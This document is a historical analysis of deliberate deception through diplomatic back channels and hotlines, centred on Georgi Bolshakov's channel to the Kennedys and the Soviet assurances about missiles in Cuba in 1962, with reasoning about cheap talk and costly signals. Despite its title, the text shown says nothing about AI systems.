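# Deliberate Deception Through Diplomatic Back Channels in Nuclear Crises, and What It Means for AI Crisis Channels

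## Back channels, hotlines and why their messages are hard to believe

A back channel is a confidential route between leaders that bypasses their foreign ministries, usually through a trusted individual. Governments in nuclear crises have used back channels to test concessions and deliver warnings, and some have used them to deceive. Leaders use a back channel because they trust the person at the other end, and that trust makes them more likely to believe a lie sent through it. The lie is also less likely to be challenged, because very few people on the receiving side know the message exists and even fewer know enough to question it.

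### What each kind of link offers

Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, defined back-channel talks as secret official negotiations that run either alongside the acknowledged "front channel" or in place of it. His evidence came mostly from the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s, but much of what he found also applies to nuclear rivals. Back-channel negotiators tend to be closer to the top leader than ordinary diplomats are, so they can discuss more options and commit to a tentative deal more readily. Secrecy also lets a leader consider concessions that domestic opponents would attack. Sometimes the go-between holds no office, as with a journalist, whom a government can always disown. Journalists carried messages in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and during the efforts to free the American hostages in Iran in 1979 and 1980.

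Deniability makes a message harder to believe, because the receiver cannot be sure whose words he is hearing. Secrecy can also exclude people who would catch problems in a message. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, hid his diplomacy with the Soviet Union and China from the US secretary of state. A weapons specialist might notice that an assurance covers one class of missile and leaves out another, but only if someone shows it to him. Secrecy also makes it harder to establish later what happened. Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister who helped to draft a secret framework for peace in Stockholm in 1994 and 1995, said that he had kept Foreign Minister Shimon Peres informed but not Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin was assassinated in November 1995, and as Wanis-St. John pointed out, nobody can now corroborate the story.

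A hotline is an official, standing communication link between governments for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the hotline cut the time for a message between the two heads of government from hours to minutes. The two governments chose teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular memory, because telephone calls would have depended on rapid translation, whereas written text gave leaders time to read and answer with care. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records that each side also took responsibility for keeping the link running on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government.

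A hotline fixes some of the faults of a back channel, because the receiver knows which government is speaking and has its exact words in writing. But the 1963 memorandum guaranteed only that messages would be delivered, and none of its clauses dealt with whether they would be true. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, presented the link as a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". That risk exists even between governments that would tell each other the truth if they could get through in time. The American negotiators, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), wanted to keep the line for emergencies moving too fast for normal consultation, which are also those in which the receiver has the least time to check a message.

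A hotline also does not oblige anyone to answer. North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South in February 2016, after Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not answer again for almost two years.

### Lies, misleading truths and honest mistakes

Deception is an act meant to make another party believe something false, whether by a lie, a misleading truth or a deliberate omission. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is narrower because it requires that the victim end up with the false belief. Failed attempts also matter when judging a government's conduct, so the record should include lies that nobody believed.

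Suppose a government has secretly stationed missiles abroad and a rival asks about them. If its envoy knows of the missiles and says there are none, he is lying, because he states something he believes to be false and intends the other person to accept it. He could also say, "We have shipped no missiles this month," which is true if the last shipment sailed the month before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter. Or he could change the subject and leave the rival's mistaken belief uncorrected. On the traditional view this omission is not a lie, because he has stated nothing about the missiles, but it is still deceptive if he keeps quiet in order to preserve that belief.

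The envoy may, however, know nothing about the missiles. If his government has told him that there are none and he repeats this in good faith, he is an unwitting messenger. He is not lying, because he believes what he says. The people who briefed him are responsible for the deception, and he won't show the usual signs of a liar, such as hesitation or over-careful phrasing, because he has nothing to hide.

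A message can also be false, or carry no authority, without anyone having set out to deceive. The classic case is from 26 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis. John Scali, an ABC News reporter, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the local station chief of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Scali brought the State Department what he took to be a Soviet offer: the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases in Cuba under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk regarded it as the first concrete proposal from Moscow. A private letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, arrived late that afternoon with a similar but vaguer suggestion, and President Kennedy's advisers interpreted the two together.

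Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found no sign in Feklisov's cables that Moscow had sent him. Feklisov reported that Scali was frightened of war and asked whether Castro might offer to dismantle the missiles. Scali's account attributes both the fear and the proposal to Feklisov, and Fursenko and Naftali doubted that anyone will ever establish which man proposed the deal. Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally, but the KGB did not know that Feklisov had opened a line to the White House. His cable reached Moscow the next afternoon and sat in the KGB chairman's office for about four hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry had a copy, Khrushchev had already sent Kennedy a second letter with different terms.

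This misunderstanding did little damage, but an earlier one may have done more. On 23 October two other journalists, acting for the president's brother Robert, met Georgi Bolshakov, the Soviet intelligence officer who served as the Kennedys' private line to Moscow. Bolshakov reported that both had raised a trade of American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. An article in The American Interest argues that the president had apparently authorised no such offer. Robert Kennedy may have misunderstood his brother's position, the journalists may have garbled a two-stage proposal, or Bolshakov may have misheard them. The article concludes that Bolshakov's report probably helped persuade Khrushchev to demand the trade in public on 27 October, which made that day one of the most dangerous of the crisis.

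### How much a denial is worth

Economists and political scientists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes the same effort and carries the same risk whether it is true or false. "We have no missiles there" is an example. Whether it should change the receiver's mind depends on what he thinks a sender who did have missiles there would say.

Suppose that before any message arrives, the receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender has secret missiles. In a hundred such situations, the sender would have missiles in 20. A sender without missiles always denies having them. If a sender with missiles would always deny it too, the receiver would hear a denial in all hundred situations, and there would still be missiles in 20 of them, so his estimate should stay at 20%.

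If he instead assumes that a guilty sender would deny only 30% of the time, and would otherwise stall, change the subject or admit guilt, the 20 guilty situations yield only 6 denials. Of the 86 total denials, 6 are then false, and the estimate drops to about 7% (0.06/0.86).

Trusting a messenger has the same effect as that second assumption. A leader who thinks "he wouldn't lie to me about this" has lowered his estimate of how often the sender would issue a false denial, usually without putting a number on it. If the sender would in fact deny having missiles whether or not they were there, the chance of missiles is still 20%, nearly three times what the leader now believes. A deceiver benefits from the gap between those two figures, which widens as trust grows.

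An unwitting messenger makes this worse, because the leader can judge his honesty correctly and still be deceived. Suppose the messenger would refuse to deliver seven out of ten lies he recognised. He will still deliver every lie he doesn't recognise, so his honesty doesn't protect the leader once his superiors have decided to keep him ignorant. A leader can be misled in the same way when he hears the denial twice. If he treats a second trusted messenger as an independent witness who would also deliver only 30% of the lies he recognised, his estimate falls from 7% to about 2%. But if both messengers got their story from one office in the sender's capital, the second denial should not change his estimate at all.

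A costly signal would change his estimate, and should, because it is an act or message that a deceiver would lose too much by imitating. In the missile example, the sender could open the suspected sites to inspectors. Suppose an honest government would agree to this 60% of the time (it has other secrets to protect) and a guilty one 5%. In the hundred situations, 48 honest governments and 1 guilty one accept, so acceptance lowers the estimated chance of guilt to about 2%. The other 32 honest governments and 19 guilty ones refuse, so refusal raises it to about 37%.

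Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to send such a signal. He can sink costs by taking an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or he can tie his hands by making a commitment before a domestic audience that will punish him for breaking it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was looking in the 1950s for a way to make American threats of war believable. Both methods suit threats and promises better than statements of fact, and a back channel leaves little room for tying hands because the secrecy that makes concessions possible also removes the audience. A leader caught lying in private may still lose the channel and his reputation with the other leader, but only after the lie has had its effect.

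On this reasoning, leaders ought to discount what they hear in private. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested whether they do, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Moscow was pressing the Western powers over their position in the divided city. They used text analysis and machine learning to build weekly measures of Soviet resolve as expressed in private statements (from State Department files) and public ones (from foreign broadcasts), and of how resolute the White House judged the Soviet Union to be. They also compiled a list of costly Soviet actions by hand from *The New York Times*. Actions affected the White House's judgment most, followed by private statements and then public ones. According to Min, most earlier research on costly signals would have ranked public statements first, actions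 second and private statements last.

Their explanation is that officials pay more attention to a private message, which is rare, precise and addressed to one reader, than to the many public declarations they receive, which are often aimed at somebody else. This seems plausible, though the finding covers only one government's reading of one crisis, and it concerns Moscow's resolve over Berlin, not facts such as where missiles were. It also measures what the White House came to believe, so a lie that the president believed would count as a credible signal, just as a true statement would. Read that way, the Berlin documents support the worry about back channels, because Washington took Moscow's private messages seriously even though they were easy to send.

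### What it takes to prove a deception

To prove that a false message was a deliberate deception, a historian has to show that the claim was untrue when the sender made it, that the sender knew this at the time, that he meant the other side to believe it, and that the messenger delivered roughly what he had received. The strength of the proof on each point depends on the documents that support it.

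Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories, as Feklisov's case shows. In his memoirs he denied that he and Scali had discussed any way out of the crisis at their first meeting on 26 October, but his own cable from that night, which Fursenko and Naftali found in the intelligence archive, records such a discussion. Cables are biased too, because an officer writing to his superiors has every reason to make himself look good, and the two contemporary accounts disagree about who raised the idea first. The cable's routing stamps are harder to dispute. They show when it arrived and when it moved between offices, and that timing rules out any influence on Khrushchev's letters of 26 and 27 October, regardless of who raised the idea.

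Recordings can also serve as evidence. The case that the president had not approved the missile trade of 23 October rests partly on a secret tape from that evening. On it, Robert Kennedy tells his brother about the day's contacts but, according to The American Interest, does not mention the trade.

Evidence of a sender's intent is usually the scarcest kind, and there is even less of it on the Soviet side. The first batch of Russian Foreign Ministry papers on the missile crisis had 147 pages, about a fifth of a file that Moscow had already declassified. Raymond Garthoff, who introduced the papers in the same bulletin that carried Fursenko and Naftali's article, noted that many were excerpts with mostly unmarked cuts, and that they contained nothing on deliberations inside the Soviet government. An order to mislead Washington, if anyone wrote one down, would most likely be in records of those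 deliberations.

For recent crises, the archives on both sides are closed, so the available evidence is usually a public statement, a later event that seems to contradict it, and an accusation from the injured party. That is enough to allege deception, but proving it requires evidence from the sender's side, such as an instruction, the minutes of a meeting or an admission, that the sender knew the truth when the message was sent.

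## How the Bolshakov channel won trust, 1961 to mid-1962

Georgi Bolshakov was an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. From May 1961 he met Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, about twice a month, and carried messages between the Kennedys and Khrushchev on the Vienna summit, the Berlin crisis and the war in Laos. By the time he brought false assurances about Cuba in 1962, the Kennedys had dealt with him for more than a year. That experience gave them good reason to think that their messages would reach Khrushchev through him, but much less reason to think that what he brought back was true.

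### A messenger with a script

Bolshakov owed his introduction to Frank Holeman, a Washington correspondent for the New York *Daily News*. According to TIME, Holeman befriended him in the spring of 1951, when Bolshakov was posing as a reporter for the Soviet news agency TASS. Richard Nixon, as vice president, encouraged the friendship because it gave him a way to exchange messages with the Kremlin. When Bolshakov's posting ended in 1955, he introduced Holeman to another GRU officer at the embassy to maintain the link. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI* lists Bolshakov's later cover posts as editor-in-chief of *USSR* magazine and counsellor at the Soviet embassy.

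Moscow had already tried to reach Robert Kennedy by another route. On 1 December 1960, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a correspondent for the newspaper *Izvestia* visited him, apparently hoping to bring home an invitation to a summit. Kennedy was friendly but promised nothing, and warned Moscow not to test the new administration over Berlin. In *JFK's Russian Conspiracy* (Slate, 2017), the historian Timothy Naftali says he thinks the Kennedy brothers decided to try a secret channel only after April 1961, when the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had failed and a Soviet-backed insurgency was threatening Laos. But Raymond Garthoff said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the Soviets took the initiative. Each side may have thought the other had made the first move, since Holeman had been passing messages to the GRU for a decade.

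Kempe (2011), in *Berlin 1961*, writes that Robert Kennedy's press officer, Ed Guthman, arranged the first meeting through Holeman, who brought Bolshakov to the Justice Department by taxi. Evan Thomas, in an op-ed reposted as Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), dates it to 9 May and puts the two men on a park bench nearby. Citing a biography of the president, Thomas quotes Bolshakov's later recollection that Robert Kennedy thought Khrushchev's circle "wouldn't mind getting truthful firsthand information from you". Hindsight may have influenced the wording, but the offer is clear enough. Kennedy would speak frankly, and Bolshakov would make sure Khrushchev heard what he said. They talked for five hours, and Bolshakov then stayed up all night before cabling a full report to Moscow.

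Naftali counts at least 35 meetings over the next 19 months, many of them in Kennedy's office. Bolshakov also became a family friend. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was a child at the time, remembered him teaching the children Cossack dances. In a passage reprinted in Gateway to Russia's *How Kennedy & Khrushchev’s secret correspondence saved the world*, he recalled that the family knew Bolshakov was a spy, which excited the children and horrified the State Department.

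The Kennedys knew Bolshakov's profession, but they could not see how little freedom he had. According to Kempe, Moscow decided which subjects he could discuss and even how he should raise them. Unlike Robert Kennedy, he could not bargain, and he knew little of what Khrushchev was really thinking. His superiors could therefore easily use him as an unwitting messenger.

### Vienna and the test ban

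The channel was first used to prepare for Kennedy and Khrushchev's meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. From the first conversation, Bolshakov could report that the president was ready for a summit and feared that Khrushchev thought him weak. He could also report that Kennedy did not want to negotiate over the status of Berlin and wanted, above all, a treaty banning nuclear tests.

The main obstacle to a test ban was inspection. Seismographs often could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In public it insisted on 20 inspections a year. According to Slate, Robert Kennedy told Bolshakov that 10 would be enough if the Soviet Union proposed that number. This was a real concession, and the president could not have made it openly in Washington without an outcry.

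He got little for it. Kempe found that Robert Kennedy left the first meeting wrongly believing that Khrushchev would accept the president's conditions for the summit. Kempe concluded that Khrushchev had "effectively misled the president" about what the Soviet side would accept. In Vienna, Khrushchev threatened to force an immediate crisis over Berlin, and the two leaders reached no agreement on nuclear testing. That autumn the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium that both superpowers had observed for three years.

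It is harder to tell whether Moscow meant to create that false impression. Kempe had Soviet records and Bolshakov's recollections, but his American sources were limited to an oral history he called unsatisfying and the memories of a few other participants. Naftali put more of the blame on American hopes. He thought Khrushchev wanted an arms-control agreement less than Kennedy did and distrusted the president's offer. The Kennedy brothers were eager for a test ban and may have read encouragement into a script that made no specific promises. On this evidence, the Vienna episode is a case of alleged deception, and honest misunderstanding is a serious alternative explanation.

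On 8 August 1962, more than a year after the Vienna summit, the president asked Llewellyn Thompson, who had just left his post as ambassador in Moscow, why Khrushchev had taken "such a tough tone" there (White House tape, transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings*, Naftali 2001). Thompson thought it had to do with the Soviet quarrel with China. He also said he did not expect Moscow to agree to any on-site inspections, since the Soviets believed the American military wanted to use the visits to locate missile sites. If he was right, the difference between 20 inspections and 10 had never mattered much. Kennedy could have asked him about inspections in May 1961, before his brother disclosed the figure, but he would have had to tell a diplomat about the secret channel.

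Talks on Laos went better. Kennedy had proposed a neutral Laos through the channel before Vienna, and he and Khrushchev agreed on it at the summit. It was the meeting's one substantial agreement. According to a State Department record, Kennedy told congressional leaders on 6 June that Laos had been the most important subject of the first day. The back channel may have helped by letting Khrushchev consider the idea in advance. But neither government wanted to fight over Laos, so the proposal served both, and its success is only weak evidence that the messenger was honest.

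### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

In October 1961 East German border police began asking American civilian officials for their papers at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing point between the American and Soviet sectors of Berlin. Washington did not recognise their authority. General Lucius Clay, the president's representative in the city, sent armed escorts to push the officials' cars through and brought up tanks behind them. Khrushchev ordered his commanders to match the Americans tank for tank. By the night of 27 October ten American and ten Soviet tanks faced each other less than a hundred yards apart, and each side had about twenty more in reserve. According to a National Security Archive caption, the Soviets had wrongly concluded that the Americans meant to break through the wall.

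The next morning at 10:30 the Soviet tanks began to pull back, and the American tanks followed about half an hour later. Robert Kennedy later took this as proof that Bolshakov was effective. In a separate article for the Atlantic Council, Kempe quotes Kennedy as saying that Bolshakov "delivered effectively when it was a matter of importance".

Historians accept a good part of this. In the interview cited above, Garthoff said the president had used Bolshakov to ask Khrushchev to withdraw his tanks first and to assure him that the American tanks would follow. The tanks left in that order. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that he had acted on his own initiative, confident that the Americans would follow. He didn't mention the private message, which would explain his confidence.

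How much the channel contributed is in doubt. Robert Kennedy kept no record of his talks with Bolshakov, and the president was working through his ambassador in Moscow at the same time. Secretary of State Rusk had also instructed Clay that entry into East Berlin was not a vital interest worth defending by force, so Washington was already preparing to retreat on that point. Naftali, who knows the Soviet files well, wrote in Slate only that Robert Kennedy's contacts "may have been" the reason for the withdrawal. Even Garthoff's support is less firm than it sounds, because he gave Bolshakov the wrong first name and described the channel as only a month old, when it had been running since May.

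The timing is also tight. At about midnight in Berlin (6 p.m. in Washington), the president was still on the telephone to Clay about the number of tanks. If Robert Kennedy saw Bolshakov only after that call, there were at most ten and a half hours for the message to reach Khrushchev and for his order to reach the tank crews. That is possible, but a year later Feklisov's cable did not reach Moscow until the following afternoon. An earlier meeting on 27 October would remove the difficulty, but without notes nobody can say when they met.

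The accounts also differ on what each side gave up. Kempe wrote that the Americans stopped their armed escorts and that Clay no longer challenged East German authority at the crossing points, so the Americans, whose tanks withdrew last, had conceded the principle. Garthoff recalled that the East Germans were again letting American officials through under the old procedure. Either concession could have been part of the bargain, or neither. The available accounts clearly describe only the American promise to withdraw the tanks if the Soviets went first, which Kennedy kept within the hour.

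### Laos again, and the troops in Thailand

The best-documented early promise made through the channel concerned Thailand. In May 1962 the Pathet Lao, the communist movement in Laos, attacked government forces, and Kennedy sent about 5,000 troops to neighbouring Thailand. On 12 June, after the rival Laotian factions had formed a coalition government, Khrushchev welcomed the "good news" from Laos in *Telegram From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). A few days later Bolshakov brought Robert Kennedy a private appeal in Khrushchev's name, and the president agreed to take troops out of Thailand.

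Some of the evidence is Soviet. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had reminded him of the president's oral promise to remove "a certain number" of soldiers from Thailand, and had said that the president had kept it. Kennedy had a motive for mentioning this, because he was asking Dobrynin to accept another unwritten promise. But Dobrynin was writing to a government that could easily have known if the claim was false, and his cable contains no objection to it. The editors' note to the cable also cites a memorandum by Robert Kennedy, one of the few American documents from these exchanges.

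There is independent evidence that American troops left Thailand. In early July, Georgi Pushkin, the Soviet delegate to the Geneva conference on Laos, complained to his American counterpart that the American deployment in Thailand could upset the settlement. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on Laos*, the American asked whether Pushkin had seen that morning's newspaper report that 1,000 Marines were leaving. Pushkin had not, so the American handed him the newspaper.

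Whether Kennedy fully kept the promise depends on what he promised. The editors describe an agreement to withdraw the whole force of about 5,000, while Robert Kennedy spoke only of a certain number. There was no written text, so each government could remember the version that suited it. In late September the president ordered American troops to remain in Thailand in case of trouble in Laos, which would fit the smaller promise but not the larger one.

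### What the Kennedys had tested

Both governments had reason to be pleased with Bolshakov by the summer of 1962. The president could try out a position without exposing it to Congress, the allies or the State Department. The Kennedy brothers did keep some subjects back, and Robert told Bolshakov that Cuba was "a dead issue". Through Robert, the person closest to the president, Khrushchev regularly learned what the president wanted and feared. He had also seen, in Berlin and in Thailand, that the president kept his private promises.

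Kennedy had learned less about Khrushchev's reliability than Khrushchev had learned about his. The withdrawal of tanks from Checkpoint Charlie suggested that a message sent through Bolshakov could produce action, but anyone there could see whether the tanks had left. The promise about Thailand was made by the Americans, so it did not test Soviet honesty. Kennedy did not have to rely on Bolshakov in either case for a fact about the Soviet Union that he could not observe. The closest the channel came to such a test was before the Vienna summit, when Robert Kennedy tried to learn what Khrushchev would accept and got the wrong answer. Bolshakov's record of carrying offers faithfully therefore did not show whether Moscow would use him to lie.

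No one was well placed to notice the difference. Robert Kennedy took no notes and reported to his brother by word of mouth, so the president had only his brother's memory and whatever Bolshakov said at the next meeting to go on. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, learned the extent of the meetings only three decades later, and the CIA knew nothing of them, according to Naftali. Had they known, Bundy's staff or the CIA could have compared what Bolshakov said in May with what he said in October, or with what Soviet diplomats were saying in Geneva.

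This also limits what historians can establish. Bolshakov met the attorney general at least 35 times, but the index to the State Department's volume of exchanges between Kennedy and Khrushchev lists only three pages for him, two of them for footnotes. Robert Kennedy discussed him in an oral history recorded on 29 February and 1 March 1964, but the JFK Library still lists portions of it as closed. Much of what is known about the conversations therefore comes from Bolshakov's reports and from Fursenko and Naftali's work in Soviet archives. More evidence may emerge. In early 2026, the website of an archive on the Kennedy assassination noted that a translation of another Bolshakov report had just come out (AARC, 2026).

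Kennedy attended one of the meetings known from Russian sources, held in the Oval Office around the beginning of August 1962. According to Naftali, he asked for a Soviet commitment to put the Berlin question "on ice" for a while, and in return offered to suspend American reconnaissance flights over Soviet ships bound for Cuba. Thompson, who had warned from Moscow only days earlier that Khrushchev was preparing another showdown over Berlin, did not know about the meeting. Kennedy had never been able to verify the word of the man he was dealing with, and his offer would have limited one of his own ways of checking what the Soviet Union was sending to Cuba.

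## Soviet assurances about Cuba in 1962 and how they were exposed

Khrushchev approved the plan to station nuclear missiles in Cuba on 7 July 1962. Over the next three months, his government assured the Kennedys, through Bolshakov and its diplomats, that Soviet arms on the island threatened nobody. An American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. Four days later, the Soviet foreign minister repeated the assurance to President Kennedy, who had already seen the photographs.

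Some of the men who gave these assurances did not know about the missiles. According to Hansen's *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), only a small circle was informed. Five General Staff officers did the early planning, and a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it. From May to October, the planners sent nothing about the deployment by cable, even in code. Members of the circle carried every message by hand, so a Soviet diplomat in Washington could not have learned about the missiles from his telegrams.

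| Date (1962) | Assurance or request | State of the deployment | Did the messenger know? | Kind of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Bolshakov asks for an end to flights over Soviet ships | Plan approved, first specialists in Cuba | Probably not | Real complaint, hidden purpose |
| 4 and 6 September | Dobrynin tells Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen that the build-up is defensive | First missiles at sea, landing on 8 September | No | A lie on the 4th and a misleading message on the 6th, both through an unwitting messenger |
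| 11 September | TASS statement | First missiles ashore for three days | No personal messenger | Play on "defensive", with a misleading claim about need |
| Early October | Bolshakov brings Khrushchev's word that the arms are defensive | Missiles ashore for about four weeks, first warheads landing on 4 October | Probably not | Play on "defensive" or a lie, depending on the version |
| 18 October | Gromyko meets Kennedy | Some missiles operational, according to the CIA | Yes | Play on "defensive" and deliberate omission |

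### The assurances from July to early October

In July Bolshakov passed on a request that the United States stop flying over Soviet ships in international waters. Moscow called the flights "harassment" and suggested that ending them would improve relations. Hansen thinks Khrushchev wanted to delay the discovery of the weapons. The complaint had some basis. Hershberg's *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes a memorandum to Khrushchev of 14 September in which two senior officers counted as many as 50 flights over Soviet ships that month, at heights of only 50 to 100 metres. One of the two, General S. P. Ivanov, was in charge of planning the deployment. The request contained no obvious lie, but it was deceptive because it left out why the flights mattered so much to Moscow that summer.

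According to Russian sources that Naftali used, Kennedy answered by offering to suspend the flights if Khrushchev left Berlin alone for a while. It is unclear whether he did. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, Khrushchev complains that American interference with Soviet ships stopped for a few days on the president's orders, then resumed. But he credits the pause to a talk with Ambassador Thompson and does not mention Bolshakov. The officers' count shows that the flights were frequent again by September, so Moscow gained a few days at most.

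The assurances proper began on 4 September, when Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin, the newly arrived Soviet ambassador, that the president was worried about the arms shipments. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) recalls Dobrynin replying that Khrushchev had instructed him to promise that no ground-to-ground missiles or other offensive weapons would go to Cuba. No such missiles had reached the island yet, but the first must already have been at sea, since the freighter *Omsk* landed them at the port of Mariel on 8 September and most voyages took 18 to 20 days. Dobrynin's promise was about future shipments, and Khrushchev knew that it was false.

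On 6 September Ambassador Dobrynin gave Sorensen, the president's adviser and speechwriter, a personal message in which Khrushchev promised that "nothing will be undertaken before the American Congressional elections" that could complicate the international situation. According to Sorensen's memorandum, Dobrynin added that the Soviet Union had done nothing new or extraordinary in Cuba and that all its steps there were defensive. The CIA staff study *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* classed Dobrynin's statement of 6 September as seriously misleading but "still short of a flat lie".

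Moscow worded its promise about the elections carefully. Khrushchev planned to reveal his defence treaty with Cuba on a visit to the island in November, after Americans had voted. If the plan worked, Americans would see nothing happen before the elections, and he would appear to have kept his promise. Sorensen would naturally have taken the promise to mean that Moscow was planning no dangerous step at all.

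Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Moscow had told him nothing about the missiles, and his conduct after their discovery supports this. In Robert Kennedy's account of their meeting on 23 October, a day after the president announced the discovery on television, Dobrynin still said that as far as he knew there were no missiles in Cuba. By then, an ambassador who knew the truth would have had little reason to keep denying it.

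The TASS statement of 11 September was addressed to the whole world, not delivered by a personal messenger. Kennedy quoted it in his television speech of 22 October. It described the arms sent to Cuba as "designed exclusively for defensive purposes" and claimed that Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was "no need" to look for launching sites outside the Soviet Union. Neither phrase denies that there were missiles in Cuba. The first depends on what the owner of a weapon says it is for, and the second describes what the Soviet Union needed, not what it had done. CIA analysts called the defensive formula "half-revealing" and thought that, if the missiles were discovered, the formula could serve as an invitation to Washington to accept them.

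Kennedy said that the statement was false, and he was probably right about the claim that the Soviet Union did not need foreign missile sites, even read literally. According to the CIA study, 40 launchers in Cuba would have increased the number of strategic missiles that the Soviet Union could aim at the United States by more than 60 percent, much faster than building long-range missiles at home would have. The Soviet government therefore had a strong need for foreign sites.

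Meanwhile, Moscow was using Berlin as a distraction. On 28 September Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would put the German problem "on ice until the end of the elections" and resume the argument in the second half of November. Kennedy had asked for almost exactly this in Bolshakov's presence two months before. On 4 November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told Fidel Castro that the talk of a Berlin settlement had been "a diversionary maneuver" to draw attention away from Cuba, and that Moscow had not intended to resolve the question then. Senders rarely admit such deception, but Mikoyan's account should be discounted somewhat. He was trying to placate an angry ally after a humiliating retreat and had reason to make Soviet policy look more calculated than it was.

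The last assurance before the missiles were discovered came through Bolshakov. In the Soviet version, Khrushchev briefed him in person while he was home on leave, and in early October he told Robert Kennedy that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, the same play on words that TASS had used. In *Thirteen Days*, he assured Kennedy that Khrushchev would in no circumstances send surface-to-surface missiles to Cuba, which would have been a lie. Kennedy may have heard "defensive" from a friend and honestly remembered it years later as "no missiles".

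Bolshakov later said he had known nothing about the missiles. No document proves this, but it fits Hansen's findings about the planning. In any case, weapons were already in Cuba when he passed on the assurances. Recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area of western Cuba by 17 or 18 September, and the *Indigirka* brought the first nuclear warheads on 4 October.

### How much the assurances mattered

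In Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, recalled that Soviet officials had denied throughout the summer and early autumn that there were or would be missiles in Cuba. He wrote that he and his colleagues had not debated in advance what to do if missiles appeared, largely because of these denials.

The documents only partly support this. Hershberg had earlier found evidence that in September and early October the American armed forces were working towards "maximum readiness" by 20 October for an air strike on Cuba, an invasion or both. Washington therefore had military plans, but McNamara regretted the lack of a considered choice between force and other responses, and it may well have lacked that. He was also writing 40 years later, and Gromyko, the official he named, gave his best-known assurance two days after Kennedy had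 learned the truth.

Robert Kennedy received most of the private assurances but does not seem to have relied on them. He wrote that he told the president about Dobrynin's promise, expressed his own doubts, and suggested a public warning. Memoirs written after a deception tend to make the writer look wise, but what he did the following week supports his account. On 10 September, six days after Dobrynin's promise and four days after the message to Sorensen, senior officials met to discuss whether to keep flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Holland (2005) reports in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that Kennedy wanted to keep the flights going "and the hell with the international issues".

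He lost that argument, and the decision did more than any Soviet message to delay the discovery. Holland attributes the decision to fears unrelated to whether officials believed Moscow. A U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and another had gone down over China on 9 September. The Soviet Union was installing SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, the type that had brought down an American U-2 over Soviet territory in 1960. Bundy and Rusk also distrusted the CIA after the Bay of Pigs and suspected that somebody might want to provoke an incident. Bundy asked the committee that planned the flights whether anyone involved wanted to do so.

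The officials replaced a single long flight over Cuba with four shorter ones, two over international waters and two across small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA called off any flight for which forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud, so bad weather spread the missions over several weeks. For over a month after 5 September, no American plane photographed the interior of western Cuba, where the first missile sites were going up. A U-2 over San Cristóbal could have found evidence as early as 17 or 18 September, more than two weeks before the first warheads arrived.

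Soviet diplomacy may have contributed indirectly. Rusk opened the meeting by asking how he could negotiate on Berlin with all these U-2 incidents. Moscow's threat of a new confrontation over the city had made losing another aircraft more damaging diplomatically. No document shows that anyone in Moscow foresaw this effect, though it suited the purpose Mikoyan later described.

The belief that Khrushchev would not take such a risk was at least as important. On 19 September, American intelligence agencies judged in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba. Moscow had never based strategic missiles outside its own territory, and the analysts did not expect it to do so for the first time 90 miles from Florida. Holland adds that they expected any such missiles to arrive only after the anti-aircraft system was complete,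 which still seemed weeks away. The deputy running the CIA that month had been complaining about the loss of U-2 coverage, but the estimate left him with few arguments.

*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) recounts how Sherman Kent, whose board had produced the estimate, defended its reasoning in 1964. He mainly argued that Khrushchev had made a bad mistake, and that analysts cannot be expected to predict exactly when an opponent will act against his own interests. The CIA's staff study gives him some support, because it describes the venture as "radically defective" in conception and blames Khrushchev's wishful thinking. But wishful thinking is common among leaders, and an estimate that assumes they are free of it will fail in just the cases where it matters. Smith concludes that knowing about such mental traps does not keep an analyst from falling into them.

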